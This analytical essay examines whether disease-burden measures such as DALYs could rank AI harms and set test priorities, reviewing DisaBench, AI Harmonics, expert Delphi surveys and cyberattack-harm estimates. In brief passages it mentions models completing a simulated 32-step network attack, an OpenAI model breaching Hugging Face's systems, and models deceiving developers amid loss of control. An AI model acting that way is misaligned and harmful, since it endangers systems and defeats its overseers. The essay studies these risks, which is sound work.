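If the disability weight is w, the answers should be 1,000/(1 − w) and 1,000/w. With the old weight of 0.60, they are 2,500 and about 1,667. The organisers required each expert's two answers to imply the same weight. An expert who valued blind and sighted lives equally would answer 1,000 to the first question. That makes w zero, so the expert would also have to agree that restoring sight is worth nothing.

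Essink-Bot and colleagues, who coordinated a European project on the weights, replied that a weight describes how severe a condition is, not what a life is worth. They added that without weights, preventing or curing a disability would bring no measurable benefit, which would really discriminate against disabled people. Arnesen and Nord preferred to believe that DALYs' creators valued disabled people's lives equally. But they quoted a 1997 defence of DALYs by Acharya and Murray, one of GBD's founders, which reports that people "prefer, after appropriate deliberation, to extend the life of healthy individuals".

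GBD has since abandoned the person trade-off, and it now counts a disabled person's death in full. *The Construction of the DALY* (Anand and Reddy, 2019) gives the example of a wheelchair user with a disability weight of 0.5 who dies of tuberculosis at 40. GBD assumes that he would otherwise have lived his remaining years in perfect health, so his death adds as many DALYs as anyone else's at that age.

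The objection also applies when someone uses DALYs to decide whom to help. Suppose treatment would give this man 40 more years. It would avert 40 years of life lost but add 20 years lived with disability, so the total would fall by only 20 DALYs, compared with 40 for a man without a disability. A test maker who ranked failures by the DALYs that correcting them would avert would therefore give less weight to a fatal error if its victims were disabled.

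Nord, Pinto and colleagues (1999), in *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes*, suggest correcting such calculations by counting a year gained by a disabled or chronically ill person as a full year, provided that the person prefers it to being dead. This treats the two men equally, but it also means that a treatment that adds a year in severe pain scores the same as one that adds a year in comfort.

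### Age, time and who bears the loss

Early versions of GBD also discounted future years and valued a year of life differently by age, with the value rising until age 22 and then steadily falling. Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found both practices unacceptable.

GBD 2010 dropped them. Anand and Reddy think this was a response to Anand and Hanson's criticism. IHME, the institute that leads GBD, credits critical feedback and advice from philosophers, ethicists and economists. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* gives another reason, which is that DALYs became simpler to calculate and interpret. The criticism doesn't apply to the current burden tables, although some economic studies still discount.

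Anand and Hanson also argued that measuring a burden and allocating resources require different information, and that it is unfair to allocate resources simply to minimise total DALYs. The total is the same whether 1,000 healthy people each lose 0.1 DALYs or ten people who are already very ill each lose 10. If an AI model gives slightly worse advice to all its English-speaking users and much worse advice to a small group who write in another language, the total does not show which group has the stronger claim to a correction.

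GBD counts a loss the same way whoever bears it. This is partly deliberate, as with its single life table for all countries. Anand and Reddy accept that such a standard can suit comparisons of burden between countries and may fit an idea of global justice. But to choose between its own health programmes, a country such as Mozambique needs to know how many years people would gain under local conditions.

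Anand and Reddy also object to using the same table for both sexes. GBD 1990 used a life expectancy of 82.5 years for women and 80 for men, whereas GBD 2010 used 86 for everyone. Since women live longer for partly biological reasons, they argue, the common table understates women's burden relative to men's. GBD's researchers defended the common table when they introduced it, arguing that society should not aim lower for men's health and that medicine may one day close the gap. Both sides have a point, because Anand and Reddy are describing the years people can expect now, while GBD's researchers are setting a goal.

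### When disabled people judge AI answers

GBD's respondents only had to say which of two people was healthier. Deciding whether an AI model's answer harms someone is harder, even for people with direct experience. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) lists 12 harms to disabled people, based on tests of AI models and five workshops with more than 100 people with disabilities. They include dangerous advice, pity, erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and denial of rights.

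The researchers then gave 175 prompts to three models and collected 525 answers. Two annotators labelled each answer as harmful or safe, from a group of four whose experience of disability covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision. The two disagreed on 143 answers, or 27.2%. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, low for erasure (0.18) and close to zero for pity (0.09).

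This is good evidence that disabled people do not share a single view of harm, but weaker evidence that the type of disability explains their differences. Four annotators are too few to separate the effect of a person's disability from the rest of her outlook, and the figure for pity comes from only 33 answers. Still, the annotators tended to give their highest severity ratings to harms close to their own experience. The choice of judges also affected the final count. A fifth person, who had no such experience, settled the disputes and called 86 of the 143 answers safe.

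Kim and colleagues had the annotators rate severity separately for urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person. They chose not to combine the ratings because dangerous cooking advice to a blind user may break no law, while an argument against letting blind people vote may injure nobody. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) would include a burn caused by the cooking advice but would leave out the harm of the argument against voting.

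### Other ways to compare harms

Several other measures include harms that DALYs omit. Economists use life satisfaction and money to measure the effects of many kinds of policy. Researchers have developed other measures for AI incidents, including the severity scale in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* and the ranking method in *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025).

| Measure | What it needs | What it can rank |
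|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction years (WELLBYs) | People's ratings of their lives, with and without the harm | Harms that make people less satisfied |
| Money | Losses, court awards or what people would pay to avoid a harm | Anything that people can price |
| CSET framework | Reports of incidents | Nothing yet, because it only sorts harms into types |
| MIT scale | Reports of incidents and a language model to rate them | Incidents within each of 13 types of harm |
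| AI Harmonics | Incidents labelled by victim, and an order of importance for the victims | Types of harm |

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If the girl in the deepfake case falls from 8 to 5 for six months, she loses 1.5 WELLBYs, whether or not a doctor would diagnose a disorder. The same method could include wrongful arrest or loneliness. But it requires surveys of victims, preferably both before and after the harm, and it misses harms that people don't know about. An applicant who never learns that a hiring tool rejected her because of her ethnicity may rate her life the same as before.

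Deaths are also hard to count in WELLBYs, because someone has to decide which point on the scale is equivalent to being dead. A person at 7 loses seven WELLBYs for each year of life lost if that point is 0, but only five if it is 2.

Analysts can compare fraud with illness by putting a monetary value on health. *The hidden costs of Dutch dietary choices* values a DALY at €50,000 to €100,000, based on Dutch society's willingness to pay for health. At those values, a fraud that costs its victims €1 million equals 10 to 20 DALYs. But €1,000 matters far more to a poor victim than to a rich one, and people's willingness to pay depends on their wealth. Privacy and fair elections have no market price, so analysts would have to rely on surveys or court awards to value them.

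CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, avoids measuring all harms in a common unit. Its 2023 framework, by Hoffmann and Frase, separates tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible ones, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. It classes deepfake pornography as intangible because it harms people's reputations and minds. Hoffmann and Frase found that people disagree more about intangible harms. For example, when a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, some would call this a disappointment, while others might say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional harm. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work.

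MIT's tracker uses ten harm categories based on CSET's work, plus psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports on each event in the AI Incident Database and rates the harm in every category on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The deepfake can therefore receive a severity rating even if no one has been diagnosed with a health condition.

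However, "negligible" includes cases where nobody reported that type of harm, so a victim's distress can get the lowest rating because a journalist left it out. Since the scale rates single events, it also misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The five levels also don't establish how different types of harm compare, so treating a level-four loss of privacy as equal to a level-four injury would require a further judgement.

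### How AI Harmonics ranks harms

Vei and colleagues argue that people can often put harms in order even when they cannot agree on numbers. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, each of which names a type of harm and a group that suffered it. They ranked nine groups by how severe harm to them is supposed to be. From lowest (1) to highest (9), the order is artists, "subjects", businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public.

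For each type of harm, the researchers calculated how the annotations divide among the groups. Their score is the area under a curve that plots the groups' ranks against their cumulative share of the annotations. With nine groups, the area simplifies to

score = (average rank of the affected groups − 0.5) / 9

If half of the annotations for a harm concern users and half concern the general public, the average rank is 7.5 and the score is 0.78.

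Political and economic harm ranked first at 0.85. Physical and psychological harm tied for second at 0.73, and autonomy (0.53) and financial and business harm (0.51) ranked lowest. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention.

The formula does not support that conclusion because it does not measure how badly anyone was hurt. A bruise and a death count equally if both victims are users. The number of incidents does not affect the score either. Human rights and civil liberties had the most annotations for any single group, with 40 for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but scored only 0.67. Political harm ranks first mainly because annotators often linked it to the general public, the group the researchers had ranked highest.

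The ranking hardly changed in tests that swapped neighbouring groups up to five times or deleted up to 80% of the annotations. But larger changes to the order of the groups can put the score for political harm anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. Reversing the whole order replaces each score with 1 minus that score, so political harm falls to 0.15 and financial harm moves from last place to first.

Vei and colleagues describe their order as illustrative and invite others to choose their own. The method can also use severity ratings of the incidents themselves, which would answer the main objection but require the severity judgements that are hardest to get.

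### Should rights be traded against health?

Any common unit sets an exchange rate between harms. If test makers counted a wrongful arrest as 1 DALY, sparing 14 people six months of mild depression would be worth slightly more than preventing one wrongful arrest.

People who reject such trades argue that a right protects a person from certain treatment even when others would benefit. The arrested man can complain that the police jailed him without good reason, and the fact that 14 strangers feel better does not justify jailing him. Otherwise, enough small health gains could outweigh any violation, however serious. On this view, test makers should set separate requirements for rights, and good health results should not make up for failing them.

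Defenders of trading rights off against health reply that testers cannot avoid it, because their hours are limited and time spent testing face recognition is taken from testing medical advice. If rights had absolute priority, testers would have to keep searching for ever rarer violations before they looked at a common, deadly error. Health is itself often treated as a right. Salomon and colleagues point out that an international covenant recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health, and that 135 national constitutions mention health or a right to it. Rights can also conflict with each other. A company that scans conversations for signs of suicidal intent may save lives, but it invades its users' privacy.

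Esposito and Hassoun propose an intermediate option for health policy, the "Ethically Adjusted Life Year", which allows some trade-offs but blocks them where one value has absolute priority over another. Someone would still have to decide which values get that priority.

The argument against trading rights for health benefits is convincing as a limit on what companies and governments may do. A police force should not excuse wrongful arrests by pointing to a hospital's success with the same software. The argument is less convincing as a rule for dividing testers' time, because every division gives some harms more attention than others. Separate scores for rights and health, like the separate severity ratings in DisaBench, would at least let outsiders see and challenge the choice.

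## Can burden data rank catastrophes that have not happened?

Burden tables record only losses that have already occurred. A table published in 2018 could not have had a row for COVID-19, which soon killed millions of people. The gravest AI risks are missing for the same reason. No AI model has helped anyone start a pandemic, so a test maker who ranked harms by burden alone would give that risk a weight of zero. The risk would enter the table only after such a pandemic, too late for testing to prevent it.

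Burden data measure past losses, so they can't rank catastrophes that have not happened. This is the most serious objection to using burden data to decide what to test. For infectious diseases, WHO avoids the problem by keeping a separate list of priority pathogens. Risk analysts more often use expected losses instead of past ones.

### Expected burden

The expected burden of a possible disaster is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happened. Counting only deaths,

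expected burden per year = yearly probability × deaths × years lost per death

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that an AI-assisted attack kills 10 million people, who lose 30 years of life each. Then

0.001 × 10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000 DALYs a year

This lets us compare the attack with harms that happen every day. In the invented example where chatbots raised their users' risk of self-harm by 5%, the attributable burden was 175,000 DALYs a year, so the attack would rank higher.

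The ranking depends on the assumed 0.1% annual probability of an attack. If the true probability is 0.01%, the expected burden falls to 30,000 DALYs and self-harm ranks far higher. If it is 1%, the expected burden rises to 3 million DALYs. The two harms have equal expected burdens at a probability of about 0.058%, or one in 1,700 a year. Better data on self-harm would make that break-even point more precise but would not show whether the risk of an attack is above or below it.

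The number of deaths is just as uncertain, and the two errors multiply.

| Yearly probability | 1 million deaths | 10 million deaths | 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 DALYs | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1% | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |

The lowest figure equals about 45 deaths at age 20. The highest is close to the world's entire burden of self-harm.

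The historical record can't narrow this range much. If the yearly probability p stays constant, the chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. ChatGPT is four years old, and by the usual 95% standard, four years without a disaster rule out only probabilities above about 53% a year. It would take almost 3,000 such years to show that the probability is below 0.1%. The probability may not stay constant, however, because each new model may be more dangerous than the last.

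Human extinction would cause eight billion deaths, with about 30 lost years of life each. At a 0.1% chance per year, that is 240 million expected DALYs a year, more than heart disease. This total leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Expected burden can therefore place a catastrophe above every disease in the table or near zero, depending on the assumed probability, which nobody can measure.

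### Asking 272 experts

Without cases to count, researchers can ask experts to estimate the probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, colleagues' recommendations, a public form and professional networks. Each expert needed at least two years' work in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people they invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 (20%) took part. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

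The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI models that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
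|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

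The threshold for a catastrophe is far higher than the thousands of deaths that count as severe harm in OpenAI's framework. Even so, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and organisations added no new AI-specific measures. They also rated the risks under a second scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

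| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

All five intervals overlap, so the order within the table means little. The intervals also show uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of opinion. An average of 21% could come from a panel that mostly agrees on 21%, or from one where a quarter of the experts say 80% and the rest give a figure near zero.

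Saeri and colleagues report that experts' typical ratings clustered around "substantial" harm, but that they disagreed most about the likelihood of a catastrophe, the extreme end of the scale. The experts disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as dangerous capabilities and misaligned AI, than about those with some record, such as cybercrime. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, only 27% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

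The word "catastrophic" also covers losses of very different sizes. A million deaths at 30 years each are 30 million DALYs. If a DALY is worth $50,000 to $100,000, similar to the range Dutch analysts use in euros, a $100 billion loss equals 1 to 2 million DALYs. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. At that rate, the expected burden is 1.4 million DALYs a year for the deaths and 46,000 to 92,000 for the financial loss. The survey doesn't show which of these losses an expert had in mind.

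Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. At 30 years of life lost per death, those probabilities imply 2.4 million to 84 million expected DALYs over the period.

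Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would also be wrong, because one disaster could belong to several categories. That calculation would imply at least an 85% chance of some catastrophe by 2030.

### From a test score to expected harm

Another approach is to build the estimate from smaller parts, some of which researchers can measure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want AI companies to share minimum danger thresholds, so they look for a common unit in which to express them. For misuse, they choose expected harm. For each route by which an attack could occur,

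expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers calculate the expected harm with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. This applies the idea of attributable burden to future harm. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the baseline harm is $50 million. With AI, they make 1,200 attempts and 8% succeed, which raises the total to $96 million, so AI has added $46 million. The researchers then adjust the added harm for how many people can use the model, so a model with restricted access adds less than one open to the public.

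The baseline for cybercrime is an estimated global cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Evidence on the chance of success comes partly from tests in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. None of the earlier models in the comparison completed it.

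Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model at Mythos Preview's level would add about $68 billion of harm a year. This figure scales with the baseline, which is uncertain by a factor of ten, so it could be anywhere from $14 billion to $136 billion. Even the lowest value is well above the $1 billion reference point they take from California's law, so their conclusion about public access holds across the whole range. Their conclusions about restricted access are not robust, because they depend on adjustments for access that are the researchers' own guesses.

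The comparison with California's law is loose because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total. About 73% of that total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, so a method designed for extreme risks has mostly measured everyday crime. The 73% is itself partly an assumption, because the researchers chose the baseline figures for ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion.

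The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If better defences cancelled three quarters of the added everyday crime, about $31 billion would remain. A more basic weakness is that the model infers real-world harm from test results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that such results remain a poor guide to actual harm because real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure.

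The $500 billion baseline also makes the Delphi results harder to interpret. At that rate, cybercrime would cost $2.5 trillion over five years, so AI would need to add only 4% to reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. An expert could reasonably have given a probability far above 21% by adding up small losses, or far below it by imagining a single attack with a million deaths.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties but give no estimate, because they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support one. Most existing tests measure what a model knows, and there are no agreed tests of how much it would help with the later, practical stages of an attack. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm, because the harm could come about in more than one way. The method thus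 works best for common crimes with plenty of records.

### Planning without probabilities

Some researchers think governments should stop ranking catastrophes that have not happened by likelihood. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that experts' views on how soon advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Even a correct ranking may not be enough. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Britain's risk assessment also excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or are judged less likely than once in 100,000 years.

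One proposal is to collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, ask which government capabilities would help in each, and then choose among the capabilities with a rule that needs no probabilities. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing serious side effects. Under another rule, the government funds only protection against the very worst cases. In a pilot, most of the rules ranked the same two capabilities near the top: mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. However, the researchers had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, and each at most twice.

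This method shifts the difficult judgement from estimating probabilities to choosing scenarios. American emergency planners wrote 15 national scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Adding five more scenarios about cyberattacks would likewise make cyber defence look more useful.

### The dispute over which harms come first

People who put catastrophes first argue that society can learn from ordinary harms, as when a developer corrects a chatbot after the first deaths, but could not learn from human extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applies this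 to loss of control over AI. If progress is very fast and models deceive their developers, there may be too little time for safety research once the danger is obvious. The report also acknowledges that preparation has costs and that the risk may never materialise.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that demands for more evidence can serve an industry's interests. It cites the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when such demands helped delay regulation. The tobacco case supports the warning about delay, but it is a weaker argument for putting hypothetical disasters first, because smoking was already killing people and a burden table would have shown those deaths.

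Critics answer that documented harms deserve more attention. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes existential risk as speculation and argues that job losses, bias and concentrated power need action now. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, saying that AI "is already killing us today". It also argues that sixty years without recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. But no AI system could have done either for most of those years, so their absence is weak evidence about current models. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face's systems killed nobody, but it came closer to the feared behaviour than anything previously recorded.

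Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, are more concerned with who decides how much risk society should tolerate. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race with China to make that decision themselves. They say this has helped to justify rapid military use of AI that would fail established safety standards.

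This contrasts with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts estimate a risk and public institutions decide whether to accept it. He also distinguished individual risk, a person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people.

That distinction matters for the 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, or about 1.25 per million people worldwide. Starr suggested an upper limit of 100 per million for nuclear power, so as an individual risk the attack would fall well below the limit. Voters might still refuse to accept even a small chance of so many deaths at once. Expected burden can't show whether they are wrong, because it is the same for 10,000 certain deaths a year as for a 0.1% chance of 10 million.

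A parliament can decide that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable, but someone still has to estimate whether the risk is that low. The AI specialists whom Khlaaf and Myers West distrust may be the only people who can test a new model for that risk. The critics' best reply is that relying on these specialists is a reason for independent checks and published assumptions. Otherwise, anyone who can imagine a terrible enough disaster can claim the largest share of the testers' time without showing that the disaster is likely.

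### Does testing for one displace the other?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He asks why society shouldn't care about both present and future risks. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that political and social damage from present AI systems could make other existential risks worse. It proposes mechanisms for this but doesn't estimate the size of their effects.

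Testing for catastrophes and testing for harms that already occur often need different people. A test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon needs biologists, while a test of long conversations with suicidal users needs clinicians. But both may depend on the same budget, and both have to finish before the same release date.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence, which concerns the public. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items on existential risks made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point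 scale.

Reading about existential risks did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. Participants in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

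Reading five headlines is a mild test, and the participants did not control any research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the distraction claim in the wider debate, since attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction.

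Institutions do sometimes narrow their focus. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright as well as more extreme risks. The 2026 edition leaves out those four subjects and covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues present it as a complement to the work of others, including a United Nations scientific panel. Whether the narrower scope reduces attention to the omitted subjects depends on whether others cover them.

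Developers also report less about some present harms than they used to. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, from 0 for no evaluation of a subject to 3 for a detailed one. The average score for environmental impact fell from at least 2 in mid-2022, when the sample included only four or five models per quarter, to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias declined too.

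This decline happened while companies were expanding their work on extreme risks, but the timing doesn't show that one caused the other. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said their company played down bias because of the political climate, and another said companies did not want to look bad on the environment. A third explanation was that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or meet a regulatory requirement. These developers gave political and commercial reasons, although ten interviews can't rule out competition from catastrophe research.

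## How could burden data be used to set test priorities?

A burden table does not show which tests would prevent the most harm, so test makers would also have to trace a loss of health back to something a model does and ask whether a test could lead the developer to change it. Public health researchers have methods for most of these steps, such as the cost per DALY averted and CHNRI's scores for research questions. The procedure below combines those methods with lessons from AI benchmark research. No company or agency has adopted it.

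### From a disease to a test

1. Define the category by an outcome and the path by which AI contributes to it. "Self-harm content" is only a type of text. "A user attempts suicide after a chatbot encourages the plan over several weeks" describes an injury that epidemiologists can count and a behaviour that a developer can change.
2. Estimate the total burden of the outcome.
3. Estimate the share that AI causes by this path. This should be gross harm, not net harm.
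4. Estimate how much of that share a realistic change to the model would avert. A developer can make a model tell people with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, but cannot supply the ambulance.
5. Estimate what share of the failures a test would reveal, and how many hours the test would take.
6. Record a range for every estimate, and who supplied it.

The first five steps give

DALYs averted = burden × AI's share × share a model change would avert × share of failures the test reveals

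This assumes that the developer corrects whatever the test reveals. Dividing the result by the testers' hours gives a figure for ranking tests.

How an answer leads to harm matters because even an accurate answer can cause it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a 2026 paper, describes a safety evaluation that covers how a user might interpret an answer and then act or fail to act. Evaluators consider the severity and likelihood of any resulting harm, whether or not the answer is accurate. A true statement that most chest pain is harmless could fail such a test if it led someone having a heart attack to stay at home.

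In the example below, only the total burdens are real estimates. All the other inputs are invented.

| | Encouraging suicide in long conversations | Reassuring someone who is having a heart attack | Giving bad advice before a premature birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total burden | Self-harm: 35.2 million DALYs | Heart disease: 193 million | Neonatal disorders: 170 million |
| AI's share by this path | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
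| Attributable burden | 35,200 DALYs | 38,600 | 170 |
| Share a model change would avert | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of failures the test reveals | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| DALYs averted | 7,040 | 15,440 | 68 |
| Testers' hours | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| **DALYs averted per hour** | **3.5** | **31** | **0.14** |

Neonatal disorders have nearly five times the burden of self-harm, but a team with 2,500 hours to test a chatbot would not test for them. Premature birth depends mostly on the mother's health and medical care, and a chatbot has little influence over either. A model that advises midwives during births would have more influence. If its share of the neonatal burden were a thousand times the chatbot's, the team would test for neonatal disorders first.

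The test on suicide ranks below the one on heart attacks mainly because testing long conversations takes so many hours. Blunt single prompts would be quicker to test, but they might reveal hardly any of the failures that matter.

AI's share is the least certain number in each column. Suppose each share could be five times too high or too low. The test on suicide would then avert between 0.7 and 18 DALYs per hour, and the test on heart attacks between 6 and 154. These ranges overlap, so the order of the two tests is uncertain. The test on premature birth would avert at most 0.68, just below the bottom of the range for suicide, so leaving it out is a safer decision. Better data on self-harm could change the testers' plans, but better data on premature birth probably would not.

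### HALF and its severity weights

Some researchers have already tried parts of this procedure. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, weighted tests of bias by the harm that a biased answer could do. They sorted nine uses of AI into three bands:

- severe (weight 3): medical decisions, legal judgments, recruitment and mental health;
- moderate (weight 2): education, recommendations and translation;
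- mild (weight 1): news summaries and general-purpose chatbots.

The bands are based on whether the harm is reversible, whether it falls on vulnerable people and how quickly it follows. Eight models were then tested on 12 datasets, mostly by changing details such as a patient's sex or ethnicity and checking whether the answer changed. The final score is a weighted average from 0 to 100, where higher is fairer.

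Mekky and colleagues' own results do not support their claim that the weights substantially changed the ranking, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place to fourth. The weighted scores put GPT-4.1 fifth, and the published "unweighted" scores match the models' results on just one of the 12 datasets, a test of stereotypes called BBQ, rather than the averages of all 12. The third column below gives the true averages, recalculated from the published results.

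| Model | "Unweighted" score as published | Average of all 12 datasets | Harm-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.5 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA 3B | 36.9 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA 1B | 22.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| LLaMA 8B | 38.2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |

GPT-4.1 is fifth with or without the weights. Weighting only makes o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini change places, and likewise the two weakest models.

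Steeper weights would have a larger effect. For the medical benchmark NOHARM, Wu and colleagues counted a severe harm 24 times as much as a mild one and a moderate harm 8 times as much. If HALF used those ratios, o4-mini would overtake Claude 4, by 61.7 to 60.0. But Wu and colleagues chose their ratios to keep the ranking of models stable, so the ratios don't mean that a patient loses 24 times as much health from a severe error as from a mild one. Burden data could supply ratios based on health loss. GBD's weight for severe depression, for instance, is about 4.5 times its weight for mild depression.

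HALF accounts for severity but not for how many people each use affects. It also sorts products rather than the ways harm can occur. Mekky and colleagues put general chatbots in the mild band because users usually understand their limits and can look elsewhere. They would move a chatbot built for medical triage to the severe band, but many people ask a general chatbot about their chest pain or suicidal thoughts.

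### Ranking the benchmarks that are missing

Another group asked which new benchmarks would do the most good. They started from a table of hazards by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, which gives each hazard a rough probability and a severity score. The group then rated how well existing benchmarks cover each hazard, from 0 to 10, and calculated

need for a new benchmark = probability × severity × (10 − coverage)

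These hazards came out highest among the most acute of the 30 or more they assessed.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Coverage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds that only confirm users' views | 75% | 30 | 0 | 225 |
| Concentration of power in AI companies | 65% | 20 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 3 | 112 |
| Loss of control over AI | 60% | 50 | 7 | 90 |
| Mass unemployment | 50% | 20 | 2 | 80 |

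A ranking that includes coverage is better than a burden table, because a second benchmark for a well-tested harm adds little. But the ranking is very sensitive to the coverage scores. Loss of control has the highest expected severity of the five, and it comes fourth only because its coverage score is 7, although the group knew of hardly any work that tests for it; with a score of 2, it would come first.

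The group acknowledged that its ratings were subjective. A bigger problem is that the formula is built as if a perfect benchmark would eliminate the hazard. Scoring news feeds for one-sidedness would not make a social media company change them, and no test of a model can stop companies from becoming too powerful. The formula has no equivalent of the fourth step above, which is to estimate what harm a change to the model would avert.

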